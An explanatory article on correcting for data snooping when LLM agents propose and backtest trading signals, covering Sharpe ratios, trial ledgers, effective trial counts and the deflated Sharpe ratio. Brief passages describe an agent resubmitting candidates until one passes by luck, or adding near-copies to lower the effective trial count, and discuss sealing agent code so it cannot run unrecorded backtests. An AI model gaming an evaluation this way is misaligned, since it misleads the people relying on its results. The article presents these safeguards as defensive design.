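# Correcting for data snooping when an LLM agent generates and tests trading signals

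## What a signal search is and why its best result is inflated

Data snooping is using the same data both to choose a model and to judge it. In investing, this usually happens when a researcher tests many trading rules on the same price history and keeps the one with the best record. Prices are noisy, so some rules look profitable by luck, and picking the best record favours those rules. Economists have worried about this since at least the 1930s, and statisticians have since developed various corrections.

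Large language model (LLM) agents have made the problem bigger. An LLM agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, writes and runs code, and reads the output. It can invent a trading rule, test it, look at the result and invent another, until the computing budget runs out. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, counted about twenty-five such systems in the eighteen months to mid-2026.

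### From a signal to a Sharpe ratio

A signal, which practitioners also call a factor or an alpha, is a rule that scores assets by their expected future returns. For example, a short-term reversal signal scores each of the 500 stocks in an index every evening by how far it has fallen over the past five days, on the theory that recent losers bounce back. A backtest simulates how the signal would have performed on past data. Each day, it buys the fifth of the stocks with the highest scores and sells short the fifth with the lowest (it borrows those shares and sells them, to gain if their price falls). It then subtracts trading costs and records the day's return. Five years of data produce about 1,260 daily returns.

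One way to summarise the result is the rank-IC, the rank correlation between the signal's scores and the returns that follow. Qu and colleagues put the average daily rank-IC of a good signal in a 500-stock universe at 0.02 or 0.03, with a standard deviation several times larger. A good signal is therefore almost impossible to tell from a worthless one on any single day, and the evidence accumulates only over years.

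The more common summary is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns. If the reversal signal earns 0.03% a day on average with a standard deviation of 0.6%, its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05. Over a year of 252 trading days, the mean grows 252-fold but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 252, about 15.9, so the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.79.

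To judge whether the reversal signal's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.79 could be due to chance, we can test the null hypothesis that its true mean return is zero. The t-statistic is the observed mean divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation over the square root of the number of observations. For this signal, that gives 0.03 / (0.6 / √1,260), or about 1.77. The t-statistic is also roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, which follows from the link between the two measures set out in *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015). Here, 0.79 × √5 is again about 1.77. This shortcut assumes that returns are independent from day to day and close to normally distributed.

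The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. For 1.77 it is about 0.08, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Harvey and Liu count both directions because an investor can reverse the positions of a signal that steadily loses money. The p-value is not the chance that the signal is worthless, which also depends on how many worthless signals the researcher started with.

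A t-statistic of 2 requires an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2 on one year of data, 0.89 on five years and 0.45 on twenty.

### The best of a thousand worthless signals

Suppose a researcher tests signals with no value, so that every true Sharpe ratio is zero. On five years of data, the measured ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Each signal has about a one in eighty chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1, so a thousand of them will include about thirteen that do. The best of the thousand will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 on average. Anyone who saw only that backtest would compute a t-statistic of 3.2 and a p-value near 0.001.

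| Worthless signals tested on five years of data | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one | Chance that at least one exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.12 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the signals are independent. A thousand variants of one idea have correlated results, so chance inflates the best of them less.

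A trial is one evaluation of one candidate signal on data, whether or not anybody reports it. Most of the inflation comes early. The first ten trials add 0.69 to the best Sharpe ratio, while going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 adds only 0.27. The length of the history matters much more. The best of 1,000 worthless signals has an average Sharpe ratio of 2.3 with two years of data and about 0.7 with twenty. Harvey and Liu cite a result by Marcos López de Prado and coauthors that seven trials are enough to produce a two-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio above 1, even when the expected future ratio is zero. In lecture slides, Harvey (2015) showed 200 random series with a true mean of zero and a volatility of 15%. The best had a Sharpe ratio of about 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, but none was significant after a correction for multiple testing.

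With many tests there is more than one error rate to control. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of accepting at least one worthless signal. Harvey and Liu calculate that ten independent tests of worthless signals at the 5% level have a FWER of 40%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of worthless signals among those accepted. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have real value, about 49 of the 980 worthless ones pass at the 5% level. Even if all 20 good ones pass too, 49 of the 69 accepted signals, or 71%, are worthless. Harvey and Liu think FWER control suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, whereas an asset manager may accept more false discoveries as the number of tests grows. The choice depends on how much harm a bad signal would do, so someone about to put all the money on one signal should care about the FWER, while someone who will spread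 it over fifty can tolerate a few worthless ones.

A search's result can also be checked on a holdout, or out-of-sample data, which is kept out of the search. The data on which the researcher or agent tests and improves candidates are called the search data, or in-sample data. Luck in the search data does not carry over to the holdout, so an inflated Sharpe ratio should fall there. In *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), a language model on its thirteenth run proposed a rule for selling same-day options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the discovery data and 3.34 on a second period used for validation. Zhang then tested it once on the holdout and got 0.26. The holdout lasted only six months, and over that period even a worthless signal's Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The rule may therefore still have a small edge, but there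 is little reason left to believe its true ratio is near 3.

### The closed loop

A search that tests a thousand signals from a list written in advance is a fixed batch. Agents usually run a closed loop instead, reading the result of each test before proposing the next signal.

*R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes RD-Agent(Q), a system built at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities that makes each step of the search explicit. The agent first proposes a hypothesis about what predicts returns, with its earlier hypotheses and the feedback on them in its prompt, and then turns the hypothesis into code. The system discards any new signal whose average correlation with one already in the library reaches 0.99, combines the rest with the best model so far, and runs a backtest with transaction costs. If the new combination beats the previous best, it joins the library.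 Either way, the agent diagnoses what went wrong or right and writes suggestions, which the next proposal starts from. After a success the agent makes its hypothesis more complex or wider in scope, and after a failure it changes the structure or brings in new variables. A run costs less than $10.

*AlphaAgent*, by Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), splits the same loop among three agents, one for ideas, one for formulas and one for evaluation. Tang and colleagues ran it 20 times with five rounds each, and the formula-writing agent drafts several candidates for every idea, so the final set of signals probably came from several hundred trials. Newer systems include *AlphaPilot* (2026), with Sharpe ratios of 2.46 and 2.86 on two Chinese stock indices, and the system that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaDiverse*.

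All of these projects split their data by date. Li and colleagues trained on 2008 to 2014, validated on 2015 and 2016, and tested on January 2017 to August 2020. Tang and colleagues trained on 2015 to 2019, validated on 2020, and tested on 2021 to 2024. But if a backtest result from the test years reaches the agent and shapes its next proposal, those years have become search data, whatever their label. Wang and colleagues guard against this by confining all feedback to an inner period and evaluating a frozen final model on a later one.

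### Three sources of error

The same loop appears outside finance. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that modify their own prompts, code and tools and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. They trace false acceptances to three sources, and a signal search has all three.

Selection among candidates in one round is the error of picking the best-scoring candidate and taking its score at face value. If an agent drafts ten worthless variants of the reversal signal and tests them on five years of data, the best one will show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.69.

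Repeated testing over many rounds gives worthless signals many chances to pass by luck. Even if the agent tests only one candidate per round, about five worthless candidates will pass at the 5% level over a hundred rounds, and the chance that none passes is under 1%.

An agent would still make both of these errors if it had fresh data for every round. Standard corrections handle them because each error depends on the number of tests run, and a correction can set a stricter threshold as that number grows.

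Adaptive reuse is a different problem, in which the agent tests candidates on the same data whose earlier results shaped them. An ordinary test assumes that nobody used the test data to choose the candidate. In a closed loop, that assumption fails from the second round on. Suppose two unrelated worthless signals, equally volatile, both show a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 by luck, and the agent proposes their average. The average will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 over the same five years because it combines the luck of both signals, but its true Sharpe ratio is still zero. The p-value falls from about 0.07 for each signal to about 0.01 for the average. An agent's revisions are usually subtler than averaging, but they also favor whatever happened to be profitable in the search data, so a correction based only on the number of trials can be too small.

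Qu and colleagues criticize existing signal-mining systems' checks for the same reason. These checks are usually a minimum t-statistic and at best a deflated Sharpe ratio, and they assume that the batch of tests is fixed in advance. An agent that sees each result before proposing its next signal can keep submitting candidates until one passes, and can then get near-copies of that lucky candidate through too.

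### Data snooping before language models

None of the three errors is new to finance. In 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles used simulations to test whether investment advisers beat the market by more than chance would allow. In 1987 Robert Merton raised the problem of adaptive reuse by a whole profession instead of an agent, asking whether a standard t-statistic is still meaningful when earlier studies of the same data influenced the choice of theory.

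Lo and MacKinlay (1990), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, calculated how large this bias could be. Researchers at the time often sorted stocks into portfolios by a characteristic, such as company size, that earlier work on the same prices had linked to returns. In the working-paper version, Lo and MacKinlay (1989) showed that even a weak correlation between the characteristic and the estimation errors of individual stocks can make a 5% test on the portfolios reject a true null hypothesis with probability approaching one. Grouping stocks averages out the noise unrelated to the characteristic but not the related noise, so the bias grows with the number of stocks per portfolio. Lo and MacKinlay also noted that data snooping does not imply dishonesty, since researchers build on each other's findings and often cannot avoid snooping.

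White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compared the problem to a newsletter scam. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall, and the following week repeats this with only those who got the correct forecast. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten perfect forecasts and may be ready to pay. White's test, the Reality Check, has the null hypothesis that the best model found in a search is no better than a benchmark. To get a p-value, the researcher resamples blocks of the price history many times to estimate how good the best model would look by chance. The test accounts for similarity between models, but it needs the results of every model in the search, including the failures.

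Bailey and López de Prado (2014) wrote *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* because computers could backtest millions of strategies and people were reporting only the good ones. Their deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) approximates the probability that a selected signal's true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero, by comparing its observed ratio with the best ratio expected from luck alone across all the trials. Calculating it requires the number of trials, which nobody knows for published research. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 factors tested in the academic literature and warn that researchers may have tried thousands more without reporting them. An agent's trials are easier to count because every backtest runs through software that can record it.

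## Recording and counting every trial

Correcting for data snooping requires knowing how many trials the agent ran, and some corrections also require the results of every trial. A rough count is usually good enough. On five years of data, the best of 1,000 worthless signals has an average Sharpe ratio of 1.45, against 1.36 for the best of 500, so missing half the trials changes little. Counting only ten of the 1,000 would lower the figure to 0.69. Counting the signals in the final report instead of all the signals the agent tested can cause an error of that size.

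### What counts as a trial

A test counts if its result on the search data reached the agent, the person running it, or anyone else who could act on it. Failed candidates count as much as the winner, including any that the agent dropped because of a quick test on fifty stocks. Every parameter setting counts separately, so a script that tries 20 lookback windows and prints the best one adds 20 trials. A proposal that never ran does not count, because it produced no result. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), language models assembled trading strategies from a fixed set of components. In one search, Claude Sonnet 5 made 100 proposals, and the system rejected 20 as invalid before testing them, so those 20 added nothing to the count.

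Leaving out failed trials distorts the deflated Sharpe ratio in two ways, because it depends on both the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless signals over five years and deletes every one that lost money. This halves the count and makes the spread of the remaining ratios 40% smaller, so the best ratio to expect from luck appears to be 0.82 instead of 1.45.

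Trials from restarts and parallel agents add up. If twenty agents run 50 trials each, each agent's record contains only 50, which implies a best ratio from luck of about 1.0, but someone who picks the best of the twenty winners has picked from 1,000 trials. Gencay repeated one discovery protocol five times and deflated each result by its own 18 trials. That is right for judging each run alone, and all five failed anyway, but an investor who chose the best of the five would have to count up to 90 trials.

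Reruns started by a person are easier to overlook. If someone rewrites the prompt, swaps the stock universe or lowers the assumed trading costs because the last run disappointed, the new run continues the same search. The options rule that Zhang tested on a holdout came from the model's thirteenth run, so the trial count for its discovery Sharpe ratio of 2.94 should also include the trials from the twelve earlier runs.

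The trial count therefore includes every search run on the same data. A team that starts a new 100-trial search on the same price history every month has run 1,200 trials by the end of the year. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, which tests whether language models can predict S&P 500 stocks from company news. They recorded every variant they evaluated and used the total to set the Sharpe ratio that a strategy had to beat. They also logged every access to the test period, since each access counts as a trial on that period.

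A researcher can leave a few tests out of the ledger of trials by saying so in advance. Gencay planted a signal that used tomorrow's returns to check whether statistical corrections would catch it, and excluded it from the ledger. Its Sharpe ratio of about 35 would have inflated the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials and made every legitimate candidate look worse.

### What nobody can count

Sometimes no record of the trials exists. Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, audited a fund-rotation strategy that predated their audit, and nobody knew how many earlier versions there had been. They kept it as a case study of how accounting choices change a backtest. Their uncertainty ranges apply only to the strategy as it stands and don't account for the search that led to it.

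Counting only an agent's own trials leaves out earlier tests by other people. The language model was trained on decades of finance papers, so when it proposes momentum or short-term reversal on its first try, it is proposing a signal that has already passed tests on much the same prices. Harvey and Liu say that choosing the number of tests takes some judgement, and recommend checking how much the conclusion changes with that number. If an agent ran 100 trials and the researcher adds the 316 published factors that Harvey and Liu cite, the highest Sharpe ratio to expect from luck over five years rises from 1.12 to about 1.33. The 316 factors are a lower bound on the number of earlier tests, though not all of them used the same years of data.

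It also helps to ask how many trials would make the result ordinary. On average, the best of about 330 independent worthless signals would show a Sharpe ratio of 1.3 over five years. That result is interesting if the agent ran 20 trials on an idea of its own, but it is weak evidence if the idea is a variation on a published factor, because other people could easily have made 330 earlier attempts. No trial count can correct for the separate problem that the model may remember how particular stocks performed.

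### A ledger that is complete by construction

A trial ledger records every trial in a search. Asking an agent to keep its own ledger is a bad idea, because any test it fails to record is lost. It is safer to give the agent only one way to get a signal's results, and to record each trial there. In Gencay's system, the model never writes code. It builds strategies by calling tools, and the ledger is complete because the agent can get results only from a single evaluation function, which runs the backtest for every finished strategy and adds a record.

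Trials are harder to count when agents write their own code, because code that reads past prices to compute a signal can also use them to run an unrecorded backtest. One solution is to run the code in a sealed environment whose only output is a table of scores, which goes to the evaluation function and never to the agent. Even printed error messages need filtering. Zhang's system originally accepted code and had to strip credentials, block imports and protect the evaluator. In the current version, the model fills in a short structured form with a fixed vocabulary, so there is no code to contain, but the agent can propose only what the vocabulary allows.

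A useful record holds the following:

- the candidate's exact definition, including parameters
- a fingerprint of the data version, the dates and the cost assumptions
- which agent, model and run proposed it
- the full series of daily returns, as well as the summary statistics
- the outcome, including crashes and rejections

The return series is needed to work out later how similar the trials were, though it is the item people are most tempted to drop. Five years of daily returns take about 10 kilobytes per trial, so a thousand trials need only about 10 megabytes. The evaluator should write the record before it shows the agent the result, so that a crash cannot leave a test that was seen but not logged.

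Append-only storage lets the system add records but not change or remove them. Zhang enforces this with a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the underlying data change at all. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so editing, deleting or reordering an old record breaks the chain and stops the campaign. The chain alone does not reveal whether someone has rebuilt the whole ledger or cut off its end, so the operator can deposit the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals. Zhang also counts the ideas the model formulated and the ideas the system tested, and uses only the second count in the corrections.

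The last check is to replay the search's decisions from its records. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a November follow-up to the August study above, moved the acceptance threshold inside the search loop. A separate program then recomputed every threshold, acceptance and stopping decision from each run's recorded results, and all 53 runs matched exactly. This proves that the system followed its own rules on the recorded numbers, but checking the recorded Sharpe ratios requires rerunning the backtests from the stored definitions and data. The ledger also has to store the model's proposals, because the model samples them at random and they can't be regenerated.

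### The effective number of trials

A thousand versions of one momentum signal, with lookback windows from 100 to 1,099 days, have correlated results, so they count as fewer than a thousand independent trials. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce the same selection effect as the correlated trials actually run. The three common ways to estimate it can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

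The Kish formula, which comes from survey sampling, is the simplest:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

Here N is the nominal number of trials and ρ̄ is the average pairwise correlation between the trials' return series. With ρ̄ = 0 the effective number of trials is N, and with ρ̄ = 1 it is 1.

The eigenvalue method starts from the table of correlations between every pair of trials. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the trials' total variation lies along each of a set of uncorrelated directions. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, the trials are mostly repeats. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) estimates the effective number of trials as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For a correlation table, this equals N² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations, including those on the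 diagonal, where N is the number of trials.

Clustering sorts the trials into groups and counts each group as one trial. *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2019) introduced this use of clustering. The algorithm converts the correlation between each pair of trials into a distance, tries different numbers of groups, and keeps the grouping in which trials are close to others in their group and far from other groups. The researcher then merges each group into one return series.

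If 1,000 worthless signals are tested on five years of data and every pair has the same correlation ρ, each signal's luck has a part that all 1,000 share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all of them up or down together and averages out to zero. The search selects on each signal's own part, which is smaller than the total by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The average best Sharpe ratio is therefore 1.45 × √(1 − ρ).

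| Correlation between every pair of the 1,000 trials | Kish count | Eigenvalue count | Average best Sharpe ratio from luck | Independent trials that would give the same best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 91 | 1.38 | about 570 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.03 | about 56 |

Both formulas give counts that are far too low here. At a correlation of 0.1, the Kish count implies that luck would produce a best ratio of 0.69, but luck actually produces 1.38. The Kish formula gives the number of independent observations that would estimate a mean equally well, and the best of a group behaves differently from its mean. Clustering does not help either, because no group is distinct from the others.

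Suppose the same 1,000 trials instead form ten families of 100 near-copies, with no correlation between families. The average correlation is again 0.1, but this time all three methods give ten, which is right. So the count depends on how the correlations are arranged as well as on their average.

Nikolopoulos's simulations show the same pattern with the eigenvalue method. For 500 worthless strategies in 25 families of exact copies, the method estimated 25.5 effective trials and predicted a best t-statistic of 2.31, close to the observed 2.26. For 500 strategies in one family with a correlation of 0.6, it estimated 2.8 effective trials and predicted a best t-statistic of 1.34, well below the observed 2.56. A similar problem arose in another simulation, which tuned a boosted-tree model on pure noise. The 400 settings had an effective number of 2.9, but the best of them had an average t-statistic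 of 2.56, about what 50 independent trials produce.

The correlations in the formula should also come from the returns of the positions the strategy would have held, rather than from its predictions. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 sets of predictions with a correlation of 0.9, which had an effective number of 1.24. When the strategies traded only on strong predictions, the effective number of their trading signals rose to as much as 3.34, because they no longer traded on the same days. The scoring method in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates the effective number from the parameter settings that the search tried. This is quick for a grid of settings of one strategy, but similar settings need not give similar returns, and signals that an LLM writes as free-form formulas have no common list of parameters to compare.

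Clustering can greatly reduce the trial count. Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, tested 21,653 usable configurations of a neural-network strategy on South African shares, and their algorithm grouped them into three clusters. With three clusters, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck was 0.21, well below the strategy's 0.64. With 100 clusters and the same spread between them, it would have been about 0.63. Three may be a fair count, since two of the clusters split neatly into short-horizon and long-horizon versions, but the comparison with luck depends heavily on how many clusters the algorithm finds.

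The count and the spread must also come from the same set of trials. A correlation of 0.5 already reduces the standard deviation of the 1,000 trials' Sharpe ratios from 0.45 to about 0.32. Multiplying 0.32 by the factor for 1,000 trials gives the correct 1.03. Multiplying it by the factor for a Kish count of two gives 0.18, which is too low because it corrects for the correlation twice. A researcher can use either the nominal count with the spread across all trials or the number of clusters with the spread across clusters.

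### How independent an agent's trials are

In the November study, Gençay measured the effective number of trials after each search, using the same procedure for every run. The searches used GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 and covered either 453 US stocks or 39 exchange-traded funds. About 100 nominal trials amounted to 6 to 8 effective trials by the eigenvalue count and 10 to 32 by the Kish count. Counting distinct hypotheses instead of return streams gave 22 to 44. In the full-length runs, 42% to 69% of candidates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier one. GPT-4.1 produced about 25 distinct hypotheses per hundred trials, while Claude produced more than 40.

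The Kish counts are higher than the eigenvalue counts, the reverse of the 1,000-trial example, probably because some signals are negatively correlated. The Kish formula averages signed correlations, so negative correlations between momentum and reversal signals offset some of the positive correlation among near-copies and raise the count. Reversing the sign of a whole return series doesn't change the eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue count treats a signal and its mirror image as one. Gençay's loop came from the August system, which prompted the model with momentum and reversal ideas in turn, so opposed signals were probably common. The Kish counts imply an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.09, even though about half the candidates were near-copies of earlier ones.

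Neither number is a safe trial count to use for deflation. The eigenvalue method suits tight families of near-copies, but it understates the role of luck when candidates are only loosely related, as many of these were. It also does so for mirror-image signals when the search looks only for positive Sharpe ratios, since one of each pair always has a positive result. The 6 to 8 is better evidence about how the agents searched. They mostly varied a handful of themes, so a budget of 100 trials produced much less exploration than it seemed to.

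### Which count to use

The nominal trial count N is conservative when the agent produces families of near-copies. In Gençay's searches, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck was 0.19 to 0.36 higher with the nominal count than with the effective one. A signal with a modest true edge could therefore fail only because the nominal count was used.

An effective count is more accurate when the trials form clear families, but an agent can lower it by adding near-copies of a signal. Suppose the ledger holds 100 unrelated signals and the agent adds 100 near-copies of one of them. The nominal count rises from 100 to 200, but the Kish and eigenvalue counts both fall from 100 to 3.9, and the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck over five years appears to drop from 1.12 to 0.45. The original 100 results are still there, so the best ratio expected from luck cannot actually have fallen. The agent need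 not intend this, since half its candidates may be near-copies anyway. Clustering is less affected because the copies should all land in one group, but the result then depends on the algorithm separating the other 99 signals. Because the effective count can be lowered this way, Gençay uses the nominal count for every decision during the search and computes the effective count only afterward. The copies also shrink the spread of Sharpe ratios, which needs a separate defence.

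Rejecting duplicates before testing them brings the two counts closer together. Gençay's system rejects exact duplicates but tests near-duplicates and counts them as trials. Zhang's also rejects near-duplicates, such as an old idea with one number changed, and admits at most two candidates from any family, so 50 trials test 50 different ideas. The stricter rule uses fewer trials but may reject the one setting that works. The system should decide before the backtest, using only the candidate's definition or scores, because a candidate rejected after its backtest still counts as a trial. Different definitions can still produce similar returns, as when 22 to 44 hypotheses corresponded to only 6 to 8 return streams, so correlation still needs to be measured afterwards.

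A threshold applied while the agent is still searching should use the nominal count. A final report should give the nominal result first, then the result based on the effective count, meaning the number of clusters, and the spread between them. If a signal passes on both counts, the choice between them does not matter. If it passes only on the effective count, the evidence depends on how someone grouped the trials, and it is better to collect more data. White's Reality Check avoids the choice because it works from the return series of all the trials, provided the ledger has kept them.

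## Computing the deflated Sharpe ratio

Computing the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) requires the selected signal's returns in excess of a suitable benchmark, the number of trials, and the spread of Sharpe ratios across those trials. The calculation estimates how high a Sharpe ratio luck would produce over the whole search, then compares this with the signal's ratio, accounting for the uncertainty in the signal's ratio.

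The formulas use Sharpe ratios per observation. With daily returns, an annual ratio of 2.0 becomes 2.0 / √252, or 0.126. Entering the annual figure makes the correction for fat tails 252 times too large.

### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

The mean and the standard deviation in a measured Sharpe ratio both contain error. For T independent returns, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

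SE = √[(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) / (T − 1)]

The 1 in the numerator comes from the error in the mean. The last term comes from the error in the standard deviation, which grows with kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are (3 for a normal distribution). The middle term comes from the correlation between the two errors. Negative skewness means occasional large losses, and a sample that misses them overstates the mean and understates the standard deviation, so both errors raise the Sharpe ratio. For normal returns the numerator is 1 + SR²/2.

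On daily data these corrections are usually small because the daily ratio is small. For an annual ratio of 2.0 over five years, the standard error is 0.449 with normal returns and 0.469 with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 10. It reaches 0.547 with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, as might occur in a strategy that sells options. Pav (2026), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, simulated 100 strategies with fat-tailed returns over 1,260 days. Tests of the best strategy were slightly too lenient without a kurtosis correction and slightly too strict with it.

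Skewness and kurtosis matter more in monthly data. One widely used example is a hedge fund with 24 months of returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.456, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The formula for normal returns gives a standard error of 0.21, and allowing for skewness and kurtosis raises it to 0.33.

### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, tests a single signal against a benchmark ratio SR*:

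PSR(SR*) = Φ[(SR − SR*) / SE]

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The PSR equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. The reversal signal, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.79 over five years, has a PSR of 0.96 against a benchmark of zero. It passes because the PSR is one-sided, although its two-sided p-value of 0.08 fails the 5% test. If a search can reverse a losing signal, it should therefore count the reversed version as another trial.

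Solving the same formula for T gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns needed to reach a PSR of 0.95:

MinTRL = 1 + (1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) × (1.645 / (SR − SR*))²

With normal daily returns and a benchmark of zero, a signal with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 needs a track record of 173 trading days, one with 1.0 needs 2.7 years, and the reversal signal needs 4.3 years. The required length rises quickly with the confidence level. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019) gives 43 years for a ratio of 0.5 at 99.9% confidence.

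*Equity Strategy Backtesting* stresses that the minimum track record length does not depend on the number of trials. A signal can easily meet it and still have been selected from a large search by luck.

### The best ratio expected from luck

The DSR corrects for the search by raising the benchmark from zero to the best ratio expected from N worthless trials:

SR0 = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))]

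V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718.

The formula comes from extreme value theory. If N worthless signals have independent, normally distributed Sharpe ratios around zero, on average one of them exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations. For 1,000 trials that level is 3.09. The best ratio averages slightly more, because it can overshoot the level by a lot but rarely falls far short of it. When N is large, the best ratio approximately follows a Gumbel distribution with its mode near this level and its mean higher by γ ≈ 0.577 times its scale. The scale is the gap between the formula's two Φ⁻¹ terms, here 3.38 − 3.09, or 0.29. The average best is therefore 3.09 + 0.577 × 0.29, about 3.26 standard deviations, and multiplying by √V converts it to a Sharpe ratio.

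With five years of data, luck alone gives annual Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of 0.447. The formula then puts the expected best ratio at 0.70 for 10 trials, 1.13 for 100, 1.46 for 1,000 and 1.73 for 10,000, all within 0.02 of the exact averages given earlier. For 45 trials it gives 1.0, which explains why Bailey, Borwein and colleagues warn against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data. The minimum backtest length is the number of years needed to keep the expected best ratio at or below a chosen value. A common shortcut, 2 ln N divided by the square of that value, overstates the years needed, giving 7.6 instead of five for 45 trials and a ratio of 1.0, so it is conservative.

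### A worked example

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of Bailey and López de Prado is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) with SR0 as its benchmark. Suppose the best of 1,000 trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years (1,260 daily returns), the trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.447, and returns are normal.

1. The daily ratio is 2.0 / 15.87 = 0.1260.
2. The bar is 0.447 × 3.255 = 1.456 a year, or 0.0917 a day.
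3. The numerator of the standard error formula is 1 + 0.1260² / 2 = 1.0079, so the standard error is √(1.0079 / 1,259) = 0.0283 a day.
4. The signal lies (0.1260 − 0.0917) / 0.0283 = 1.21 standard errors above the bar.
5. Φ(1.21) is 0.89.

The signal fails the usual 0.95 threshold, even though its PSR against zero is above 0.9999. It would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.20 to pass.

| Case (observed annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0) | Bar | DSR |
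|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials, five years, spread 0.447, normal returns | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 10 trials | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| 100 trials | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 trials | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Three years of data | 1.88 | 0.58 |
| Ten years of data | 1.03 | 0.999 |
| Spread of 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Spread of 0.6 | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| Skewness −0.5, kurtosis 10 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Skewness −3, kurtosis 30 | 1.46 | 0.84 |

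Each row after the first changes only the item named, except that the rows for three and ten years also adjust the spread that luck produces. The signal passes with up to about 240 trials. The length of the history matters a lot because it affects both the bar and the standard error. A signal that kept its Sharpe ratio of 2.0 would reach a DSR of 0.95 after about six years. Fat tails matter least. The spread matters as much as the trial count but gets much less attention.

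### Measured spread or theoretical spread

You can measure V as the variance of the Sharpe ratios in the ledger, as Gencay does, or calculate the variance that sampling error alone would produce, which is (1 + SR²/2) / (T − 1) for normally distributed returns.

The measured variance includes any effects of fat tails and of correlation between trials, but it also includes real differences between the signals. Suppose the candidates' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4. Combined with sampling error of 0.447, this gives a measured standard deviation of 0.6, and the DSR in the example falls from 0.89 to 0.54. It falls even though the signals are more promising as a group, because the formula treats all the extra variation as luck.

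Trading costs can distort the measured variance far more. Over 139 days, Dehkordi and colleagues tested trading strategies based on company news, many of which turned over their whole capital several times a day. After costs, the annual Sharpe ratios of the twelve main strategies ran from −11.35 to 1.50, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. With their 545 logged trials, that spread would have put the bar at almost 12 a year. Most of their other trials had produced rank correlations and losses rather than Sharpe ratios, so they used the theoretical variance, which put the bar at 0.26 a day, or 4.2 a year.

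This is still a very high bar, mainly because the test period lasted only 139 days. It is also higher than selection on those days required, because the team had run many of the 545 trials on earlier validation data, and those trials could not inflate a result from a test period that the team opened once. Counting them did not change the verdict. The best strategy after costs had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50 and a DSR of 0.024. Even without deflation, its PSR against zero would be only about 0.87 if returns were normal. The ledger later grew to 1,620 trials, which raises the bar from 4.2 to about 4.6.

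A measured variance can also be too small. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, could rerun only seven variants of its exit rule and estimated the variance from those, although its earlier trials had also varied the entries and the limit on purchases. With seven independent, normally distributed values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, and the bar changes in proportion. Variants with the same entries are also likely to have similar results, which would make the estimate too low.

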